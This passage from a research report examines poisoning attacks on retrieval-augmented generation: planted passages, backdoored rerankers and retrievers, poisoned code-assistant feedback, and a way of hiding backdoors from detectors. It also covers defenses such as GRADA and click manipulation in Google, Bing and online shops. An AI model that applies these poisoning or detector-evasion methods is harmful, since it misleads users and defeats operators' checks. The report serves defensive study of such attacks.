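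When the language model reads more passages, genuine evidence can also influence its answer. The next table shows the version with small edits on Natural Questions. The collection always contains five planted passages, and the averages again follow from the retrieval scores.

| Passages the model reads | Planted, on average | Other, on average | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
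| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 61.0% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 73.4% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 74.4% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 72.2% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 59.8% | 21.6% |

Doubling the list from five to ten passages added almost no planted text, because nearly all of it was already in the first five. It added about four more passages from the genuine collection, and false answers fell by 12 points. With equal numbers of planted and other passages, false answers were still almost three times as common as correct ones, though not all of the other passages contained the answer.

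The share of false answers also depended on the language model. With the same five passages, it ranged from 67.2% for Qwen2.5-14B to 88.6% for Vicuna-7B.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, changed the number of true passages instead. Using a system without a reranker, they compared 13 attacks on ordinary datasets and on versions with many extra texts that contain the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the extra texts reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 62% to 11%, but only halved its retrieval score, from 0.96 to 0.48. The larger drop in false answers suggests that the true passages both displaced false ones and made the model less likely to use those that remained.

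When Zhang and colleagues retrieved more passages from these richer collections, more planted text reached the model, but the attacks did not succeed more often. On the original Natural Questions, most attacks worked well regardless of how many passages the model read. Retrieving more passages therefore helps mainly when the collection contains more good evidence.

Planting more text does not always help the attacker either. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, studied a system that writes code after reading four examples from earlier users. They replaced one to four of the examples with malicious ones and measured how often GPT-3.5 did what the attacker wanted. Some malicious examples contained an instruction, while others contained only a comment, such as a link to a harmful website, that the attacker hoped the model would copy. The ranges cover two texts of each kind and two retrievers.

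| Malicious examples among the four | Model follows the instruction | Model copies the comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–16% | 0–0.4% |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 4–14% |
| 3 | 0–0.7% | 37–60% |
| 4 | 0–0.7% | 95–97% |

Copying depends on a pattern, which takes more than one example to establish. The instructions worked best when planted in only one example, possibly because the model treats an instruction that appears in every example as part of the format. These numbers don't apply to question answering, where the planted text is a false fact rather than an instruction or a format. They show that planting more passages can strengthen one attack and weaken another against the same model.

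There is much less evidence about passage order. In one test, Zheng and colleagues gave the model all five passages they retrieved, so their defense could only reorder them. On MS MARCO with GPT-3.5-Turbo, reordering alone lowered attack success by 17% and raised the share of correct answers by 9%. The defense moves suspicious passages toward the end, so a false passage probably does more harm near the top. This is a single result for an older model, but such an effect would help a backdoor like the one in *BadJudge*, which put its passage first for 96.9% of queries.

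### What a backdoored reranker would probably do

A limited literature search found no experiment that measures how a backdoored reranker, or a ranker trained on fake clicks, affects a language model's answers. The effect has to be inferred from the experiments above.

A backdoor would remove the reranker's accidental filter only for passages that contain the trigger. CorruptRAG-AS's planted passages filled an average of 4.7 of the five places and produced false answers to 85.8% of questions when there was no reranker, but produced almost none with a clean reranker. The retriever had already retrieved these passages, so a reranker that promoted them would bring the attack's success rate back to near 85.8%.

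For one planted passage, the tests by Zheng and colleagues offer a rough guide. With no reranker, a single PoisonedRAG passage among five produced false answers to 41–59% of questions, depending on the dataset and the language model. Suppose a triggered passage enters the candidate set 90% of the time, survives the cut 97% of the time, and persuades the model half of the time. The chance of a false answer is then

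0.9 × 0.97 × 0.5 ≈ 0.44

The result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the first number is invented and the other two come from different systems, one of which is the weak reranker in *BadJudge*.

We can infer with more confidence which attackers would gain from a backdoor. Passages in the style that rerankers favor often get past the reranker without one, so a backdoor would mainly help attackers who want to use text that a clean reranker rejects, such as an instruction to the language model.

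A ranker that learned from fake clicks would have a similar effect on the promoted passage, but for every user and without a trigger. The simulations of click poisoning don't allow a comparable estimate, because they measure average ranking quality rather than the chance that a chosen passage reaches the top five.

In the closest experiment with a backdoored model, Xu and colleagues corrupted retrievers to hide useful evidence from a search agent when a trigger was present, which lowered F1 by 19 to 31 points. Without the trigger, F1 stayed within two points of the original retriever's score. A backdoor in a component that selects passages can therefore damage answers while ordinary tests look normal, although the size of the effect could differ for a reranker.

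### From user feedback to model output

One experiment traces false feedback through to a model's output, although the model writes code rather than ranking anything. Many coding assistants record whether programmers accept, reject or correct a suggestion, and developers can use these records for further training. Sun and colleagues built such a system locally, because testing a commercial one would have put its users at risk. They trained a code model with 350 million parameters in five rounds, using public code in place of users' corrections.

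The attacker submits corrections in which a trigger in the unfinished code leads to a harmful completion. One of the three backdoors made the model suggest an obsolete, insecure protocol when a programmer set up an encrypted connection. The table shows how often the backdoors worked when the attacker poisoned only the first round of training.

| Share of the first round poisoned | Success after that round | Success after four clean rounds |
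|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 22–79% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 91–99% | 0.1–3% |
| 1% | 99.7–100% | 31–96% |

The lowest rate corresponds to about nine malicious examples. Sun and colleagues estimate that ten accounts could supply enough of them in a system where 100,000 users share their data. At that rate, one or two rounds of honest feedback erased the backdoor, but it returned when the attacker poisoned the fifth round too. An attacker with few accounts therefore has to keep poisoning the feedback to maintain the backdoor, much as an attacker who buys clicks has to keep buying them.

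Filters did not help much. The best of three existing methods removed at most 55% of the malicious insertions, and nearly everything it flagged was harmless.

These results do not transfer directly to clicks, because a click only selects something already on the page. A programmer who corrects a suggestion supplies text, so an attacker can write both the trigger and the harmful output. With only clicks, an attacker would have to find a trigger in existing passages or plant one first, as BadRec did with product titles. Records of accepted and rejected suggestions are more like clicks, and Sun and colleagues list a result ranker trained on them as a possible backdoor target, but they did not test it.

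### Defenses that rely on the reranker

Some researchers want to turn this accidental filtering into a deliberate defense. In *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) present CEG-RAG, a system that uses a cross-encoder's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. It learns from them to detect whether a set of retrieved passages contains planted text and to identify suspicious passages, which it replaces before the language model answers. In tests on three datasets, it detected more than 85% of poisoned sets with few false alarms and lowered attack success by 89% on average.

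CEG-RAG presumably depends on an uncorrupted reranker. If a backdoor makes the reranker process a triggered passage like a highly relevant one, the two may produce similar activations. The trigger might instead leave a distinctive trace, but the developer would have to train the detector to recognize it without knowing the trigger.

Attackers can also hide the trace a backdoor leaves inside a model. Xu and colleagues hid their retriever backdoors by briefly training in a second, weaker backdoor and then removing it. A standard detector, which looks for unusual internal representations, then became worse at separating triggered questions from clean ones. Its score fell from 46.5 to 29.3 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 50 (perfect), while the original backdoor still worked. This matters even if nobody defeats CEG-RAG in the same way, because a defense that relies on a model's internal state is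 safe only if the operator knows where the model came from.

GRADA takes a different approach and compares the retrieved passages with each other. Genuine passages on one subject tend to resemble each other, whereas a planted passage resembles the question more than it resembles them. Zheng and colleagues link each pair of passages i and j with the weight

w = max(sim(i, j) − α × (sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)), 0)

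where sim is a measure of similarity, q is the question, and α, set to 0.4, controls the penalty for resembling the question. In the study, genuine passages had an average similarity of 0.82 to each other and 0.35 to planted ones. Suppose that genuine passages have a similarity of 0.5 to the question and the planted one has 0.9. Two genuine passages then get a link of 0.82 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.42. For a genuine and a planted passage, the formula gives 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.4 = −0.21, so there is no link. GRADA then passes scores along the links repeatedly, as Google's PageRank does with web pages, and keeps the five passages with the highest scores out of ten.

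The table shows the results with Llama3.1-8B. The last two columns are for questions without a planted passage.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG success, no defense | PoisonedRAG success, GRADA | Correct answers, no defense | Correct answers, GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.0% | 2.3% | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| MS MARCO | 40.7% | 12.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| HotpotQA | 50.7% | 7.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% |

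The loss on HotpotQA is serious. Answering its questions requires facts from different articles, so two useful passages may have little in common, and GRADA may discard one of them.

This version of GRADA measures similarity by word matching and has no trained model that an attacker could corrupt. It would therefore also work if run before a backdoored reranker, provided it removed the planted passage. It would help little after the top-K cut, because the backdoored reranker would already have selected the passages.

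GRADA assumes that planted passages are a minority among the candidates. Several planted passages repeating the same claim can support each other, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the defense weakens as more are planted. A copy of a genuine passage with one date changed might also get through, because it would resemble the genuine passages almost as closely as they resemble each other.

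## Click manipulation in deployed search engines and online shops

Search engines learn from clicks, and people try to manipulate the rankings with fake ones. The best public evidence comes from a sting operation, an antitrust trial and the companies' own statements. It doesn't show how often fake clicks succeed, because search companies keep their logs, filters and the weight of each signal secret.

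### A hundred made-up queries

In December 2010, Google tested whether clicks could change the results of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The journalist Danny Sullivan described the test two months later in the Search Engine Land article *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*.

Google first became suspicious of Bing because of misspelled searches. When someone typed "torsoraphy", Google searched for the correct word, "tarsorrhaphy" (an eyelid operation), and put its Wikipedia page first. Bing put the same page first without correcting the spelling. In October 2010, Google also noticed that the two engines' top ten results had become more alike across a wide range of searches.

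Google then invented about 100 queries, such as "hiybbprqag", that almost nobody would type. Neither Google nor Bing returned anything for them, apart from a few poor matches. For each query, Google forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results. From December 17, about 20 engineers ran these searches at home in Microsoft's browser, with the Bing toolbar and a feature called Suggested Sites switched on, and clicked the top results. By December 31, Bing was showing some of the planted pages for the same queries. It eventually did so for seven to nine of the 100 queries, depending on when Google checked.

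Microsoft replied in two Bing blog posts. In *Thoughts on search quality* (2011), it wrote that Bing's ranking used more than 1,000 signals, and that browsing data from customers who had agreed to share it was a small part. The next day, in *Setting the record straight* (2011), it denied copying anyone's results and compared Google's test to click fraud, but did not dispute what Google had seen. Matt Cutts of Google was milder than some colleagues, and in *My thoughts on this week's debate* he rejected the idea that Bing was purely piggybacking on Google.

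Coincidence cannot explain the matches, since the planted pages had nothing to do with the queries. The cause is less clear. Sullivan describes no comparison group of planted results that nobody clicked, so visiting Google's results page without clicking may have been enough. Sullivan also could not tell whether the toolbar or Suggested Sites had sent the data, and Google did not know why more than 90 of the queries had failed.

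It is also unclear which stage of Bing the clicks affected. In the same post, Bing described browsing data both as an input to ranking and as a way to decide whether a site belonged in its index. The clicks may therefore have made a page a candidate without raising its score. Either effect would have put the page first for "hiybbprqag", because it had no competitors.

Made-up queries are the easiest to manipulate because no page contains the word, no links use it and no honest user has clicked on a result, so even a weak signal decides the ranking. Search Engine Land suggested that Bing relied mostly on traditional signals for popular searches and used Google's results when it had few other signals. For a question about the Tay Bridge, a planted page would have to outrank many pages that contain the right words. The test showed that about 20 people could create a result where there had been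 none, which is much easier than displacing an established one.

### What Google learns from its logs

Far more is known about Google, because the US government sued it for monopolizing search. The court ruled on liability in 2024 and on remedies in 2025. User data was central to the case because the plaintiffs argued that Google's exclusive deals gave it data its rivals could not get. This gave the plaintiffs a reason to stress the value of clicks and Google a reason to play it down.

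In the remedies opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described three systems that use this data.

| System | Data | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Navboost | 13 months of queries and clicks | Remembers which web results users clicked for each query |
| Glue | Navboost's data, plus other interactions such as hovers and time on the results page | Does the same for everything on the page, including maps and images |
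| RankEmbed | A share of 70 days of search logs (the figure is redacted), plus scores from human raters | Matches queries and pages by meaning |

Eric Lehman, a former Google search engineer, called Navboost "just a giant table". The system is closer to the bandit algorithms than to a neural reranker, so a false entry for one query does not directly change the results for another.

RankEmbed can generalize, so a false preference could spread to similar queries. A court exhibit published by the U.S. Department of Justice describes it as a dual encoder (bi-encoder) that both retrieves and ranks pages. Poisoned logs could therefore affect which pages become candidates as well as their order. The exhibit says the training data was sampled from a single month, while the court says 70 days. The exhibit also says RankEmbed can do poorly on rare queries, although the court found that it particularly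 helped with them. Both may be true if the older systems did even worse on those queries.

RankEmbed needed only a hundredth of the data used to train earlier ranking models, but this does not necessarily make it easier to poison. If Google samples 1% of a log at random, about ten of every 1,000 fake clicks end up in the sample, so fake clicks make up about the same share of the data as before. The human scores also make poisoning harder, because clicking on results cannot change them.

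In an internal presentation from 2020, released as a trial exhibit by Google (2023), Lehman made a stronger claim than the court did. One slide described learning from logs as "the main mechanism behind ranking" and listed RankEmbed, RankBrain and DeepRank among the major machine-learning systems that relied on logs. Lehman testified before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that the slides were meant to cheer up the logging team during the pandemic, and that a later, important machine-learning system used no user data. The slides are good evidence that clicks mattered in 2020, but not of how much they mattered.

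Clicks are hard to interpret. Google's speaker notes for the same presentation suggest that if someone clicks three results, all three are probably bad, because the query was hard. Lehman testified that the length of a visit is also a noisy signal. A user who wants a telephone number may find it, return to the results at once and be completely satisfied.

When Google displays a direct answer above the results, a satisfied user has no need to click, so a click weakly suggests that the answer failed. A fake click may therefore not have its intended effect.

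### Rare and common queries

Navboost changes a page's score only mildly when it has little data about a query, and more strongly when it has a lot, according to Lehman in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023). This limits the effect of a few fake clicks, but Lehman did not mention fraud and presented it as a response to uncertainty. For example, two Americans' clicks on a result may be weak evidence of what an Australian wants.

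The formula is secret, but a simple invented one shows what such caution can do. Suppose that n real users have searched for something and none clicked the target page, and that an attacker adds f searches that each end in a click on it. The page's click rate is f / (n + f). Let the system multiply this rate by a confidence factor that rises toward 1 as searches accumulate:

boost = f / (n + f) × (n + f) / (n + f + m) = f / (n + f + m)

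The constant m sets the degree of caution. The table gives the number of fake clicks needed for a boost of at least 0.5.

| Real searches on record | Fake clicks without caution (m = 0) | Fake clicks with caution (m = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,200 |

Caution makes an unknown query 200 times as hard to attack and makes little difference for a common one, which genuine traffic already protects. But the fake searches also make a rare query look common, which raises the system's confidence, so caution alone cannot stop an attacker with enough accounts. Filtering out fake searches before counting would help more.

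Rare queries are also less useful to an attacker because few people see the results, and they are hard to predict. Lehman told the District Court that the chance that an incoming query has been seen before grows only logarithmically with the number of queries processed. A search agent that writes long, specific queries may often produce one that no attacker has prepared for. A system like Navboost would then have no fake clicks recorded for that query, so fake clicks could affect the results only through a model that generalizes from other queries.

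News may be an exception. Lehman described a "fast response system" that uses clicks on a new topic as quickly as possible. A new topic may soon have many readers, but it starts with little genuine click history, much like the opening rounds that several attacks in the bandit proofs exploit. Lehman did not say how this system treats suspicious clicks.

If Navboost keeps only 13 months of data, a burst of fake clicks drops out of its table after that. The damage could last longer if the manipulated ranking attracts genuine clicks in the meantime.

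Smaller search engines are probably easier targets. The District Court found that 13 months of Google's data equal more than 17 years of Bing's, which implies that Bing receives roughly one query for every 16 of Google's. If the two engines received the same mix of queries and kept data for the same period, a given number of fake clicks would be mixed with about one-sixteenth as much genuine traffic on Bing as on Google.

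### Rankings that confirm themselves

A bad ranking can also look good when it is judged by clicks. In an email shown at the trial, the Google engineer Alexander Grushetsky wrote that Navboost alone probably did more to increase clicks than the rest of the ranking system. Lehman told the District Court that this was true but misleading. Navboost raises pages that received many clicks in the past, and people tend to click the same pages again, so a test that counts clicks will always favor it.

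Lehman then explained that users sometimes click poor results. Navboost raises those results, they receive more clicks, and the click-based test records an improvement while search quality gets worse. Lehman was talking about honest mistakes, but fake clicks could start the same cycle. An operator who monitors only clicks might then mistake a successful attack for a better ranking.

Google does not usually evaluate Navboost this way. When Lehman worked there, its main measure of quality was a score based on the judgments of paid human raters. Fake clicks do not change a rater's opinion of a page, so the score is an independent check.

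However, the ratings cover very little. One of Lehman's presentations, discussed before the District Court, compared about one million ratings with about 100 billion clicks, or one rating for every 100,000 clicks. The ratings could reveal a fall in average quality, but they would probably miss an attack on a single query, for the same reason that average measures can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

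### What Google says about fake clicks

Google was evasive about its use of clicks for years. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *US Congress Investigation Suggests Google Uses Clicks & User Data In Search*, Google publicly said that it used clicks to evaluate results but not directly to rank them. Lehman's testimony contradicts the claim about ranking. In one of his slides, Lehman had told colleagues not to discuss the use of clicks in search with anyone who did not need to know.

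Lehman told the District Court that Google kept this secret because it did not want to give a clear message to people who might manipulate its results. Some colleagues thought the secrecy was pointless because nearly everyone in the industry already knew, and Lehman said Google was "already being attacked."

That is direct testimony from an insider that attacks on Google's click signals take place. It included no figures, targets or outcomes, so it does not establish that any attack worked. The court closed the session to the public a few minutes later.

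The public record contains several measures that could limit the damage: Navboost's cautious handling of sparse data, the human ratings and a correction for position bias. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025) describes a trial exhibit about an early signal that compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it. Google found that the link's position distorted this signal and adjusted for it. The adjustment was meant to make the signal more accurate, and corrections of this kind can magnify fake clicks on low-placed results, as the inverse propensity weighting example showed.

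None of these measures identifies a fake click. Google presumably has filters that do, but it has not published their error rates. *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* explains that revealing Google's specific techniques would weaken them. Another Google page gives a historical reason for this caution. After Google's founders published their method of ranking pages by links in 1999, spammers began paying each other for links.

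Google repeated the argument in its appeal. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit by Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search: "Fighting spam depends on obscurity." Reid was defending the secrecy of Google's spam scores for web pages, but the same reasoning applies to click filters. Secrecy probably makes attacks harder to plan, but it also means that outsiders cannot check how strong the filters are. Google also had a commercial interest in keeping the data from competitors.

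The Russian search engine Yandex is more open about the problem. Its rules explicitly ban faking user behavior, and it lowers the ranking of sites it catches. Such penalties suggest that site owners think fake clicks are worth buying, but not that the clicks work. An attacker could also exploit a penalty by sending obviously fake traffic to a competitor's site, hoping the search engine will blame the competitor.

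### Tying a weak product to a popular one

Online shops often treat two products as related when the same customers click both, and recommend one to shoppers who click the other. A seller can exploit this by having fake customers click a popular product and then the seller's own. Researchers at Alibaba, which runs the Chinese shopping site Taobao, named this attack "Ride Item's Coattails".

Suppose an online shop ranks the other products shown on a popular phone's page by how many of the page's visitors also clicked them.

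| Product | Real visitors who clicked both | After 300 fake customers |
|---|---|---|
| Well-liked case | 400 | 400 |
| Good charger | 250 | 250 |
| Weak case | 10 | 310 |

With 300 fake customers, the weak case moves from third place to second and appears on the phone's page, which has far more visitors than its own. It would need 391 to come first. The seller only has to make the case popular among visitors to the phone's page, not across the whole shop. If the phone had ten times as many visitors with the same habits, reaching first place would take about ten times as many fake customers, and the case would be shown to ten times as many people.

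The attack looks different from a flood of clicks on one product. Each fake customer seems normal, since many people click a phone and then a case. What's suspicious is that hundreds of accounts click the same obscure case and perhaps have little else in common. A filter that checks accounts one at a time may miss this pattern. Filtering by group may also catch genuine customers who all followed the same link from a discount website.

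Detection rates from live shops can overstate the share of fake clicks a filter finds. To calculate that share, a company has to know which clicks are fake, and it usually learns this from earlier filters or from employees who inspect suspicious accounts. The total leaves out fakes that nobody has recognized, so a filter that finds 90% of the known fakes may find a much smaller share of all of them.

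### Marketers' experiments

Search marketers publish their own tests. Typically, a marketer asks followers to search for a phrase and click a certain page, then watches whether the page rises in the rankings. Some of these pages do rise, and the posts about them are popular among marketers.

If a page rises after a marketer asks people to click on it, that is weak evidence that the clicks caused the rise, because rankings change all the time. The page may have risen because its competitors changed, because the search engine updated its index, or because the marketer's appeal led people to write about the page and link to it. A proper test would need similar pages, chosen at random, that nobody was asked to click, and a measure of success fixed in advance.

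Selective reporting makes this worse. Suppose 100 marketers each run one test, clicks have no effect, and 20% of the pages happen to rise anyway. If everyone who sees a rise publishes the result but only a quarter of the others do, readers will find 20 successes and 20 failures, an apparent success rate of 50% that is due entirely to chance and selective reporting. A failed test is also inconclusive, because the search engine may have filtered out those clicks.

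Google's test of Bing was much stronger. It used many queries that had no natural results, the planted pages were irrelevant to them, and Google reported the failures along with the successes. But Google could control the top result on its own site, which no marketer can do.

### From a click to a chatbot's answer

The trial records also link click data to language models. The District Court found that Google supplies its Gemini models with web results through a system called FastSearch, which uses RankEmbed's signals to produce a short ranked list. The steps are therefore:

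users' clicks → search logs → RankEmbed → FastSearch → passages → Gemini's answer

The court record documents each step, but there is no evidence that anyone has carried a false preference through all of them. It would have to get past Google's filters, log sampling and human ratings, and then change which few results FastSearch returns. FastSearch is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but it returns lower-quality results. It may therefore skip some of the ranking steps that would correct an error in a full search.

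Clicks do not seem to reach Gemini more directly. Google considered using click data to pretrain its base models but decided the benefit was not worth the cost. It does use "Search data" to train a model that helps write AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but the plaintiffs did not establish what kind of data this was.

Other companies can buy access to the same results. In an internal email, Google employee Tom Kubik (2024) announced the general release of "Search grounding" on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, on May 14, 2024. Customers receive information from the results but not FastSearch's ranked list, so they would find it hard to notice that a page had risen for no good reason. They also cannot retrain the ranker.

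A witness quoted by the District Court said that Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, also relies heavily on how Bing ranks its results. Bing used browsing data in 2011, but the opinion does not describe how Bing uses clicks today or guards against false ones.

Some search products for companies' internal documents, including Amazon Kendra and Coveo, have also offered both ranking that adapts to users' clicks or feedback and passage retrieval for language models. A buyer would need to check whether the passages come from the adapted ranking. If they don't, fake clicks would affect only the employees who use the ordinary search page.

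Internal search has less traffic to dilute false clicks. If employees search for the travel policy 40 times a month, one colleague who clicks an outdated version every day could supply a large share of the clicks the ranker learns from. But the attacker needs an account, and the company knows who owns each account and can limit how much any one person's clicks count. Outsiders would first have to break into an account, and might then find it easier to edit the documents than to manipulate clicks.

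The remedies ruling could spread poisoned click data to Google's competitors. The District Court ordered Google to share the click data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors at least twice. If Google's filters miss some fake clicks, a competitor's ranker trained on the data could learn false preferences from them, without the rest of Google's ranking system to correct them. Google appealed, and in January 2026 it was seeking to postpone the data sharing while the case continued.

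Clicks may also be losing importance. Lehman told the District Court that in 2018 Google's language model BERT outperformed all of the company's earlier systems at selecting direct answers, and that a successor, MUM, was trained on text from the internet without click data. Lehman guessed that search engines would come to rely mainly on such models, and that clicks would still help measure things like popularity, such as which of many relevant toothpastes people buy. Such a ranker would be less exposed to fake clicks but more exposed to text written to mislead it. Google's spam policy already covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search results.

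### No known backdoor in use

No backdoored reranker seems to have been found in a deployed system. In the known examples, researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

The lack of reported backdoors is only weak evidence that none exist. Search companies have an obvious reason to look for fake clicks, which appear in their logs, but a backdoor leaves no such record, and ordinary quality tests can miss it. If a planted passage misled a chatbot, the operator would probably delete the passage without testing whether the reranker had been trained to prefer it.
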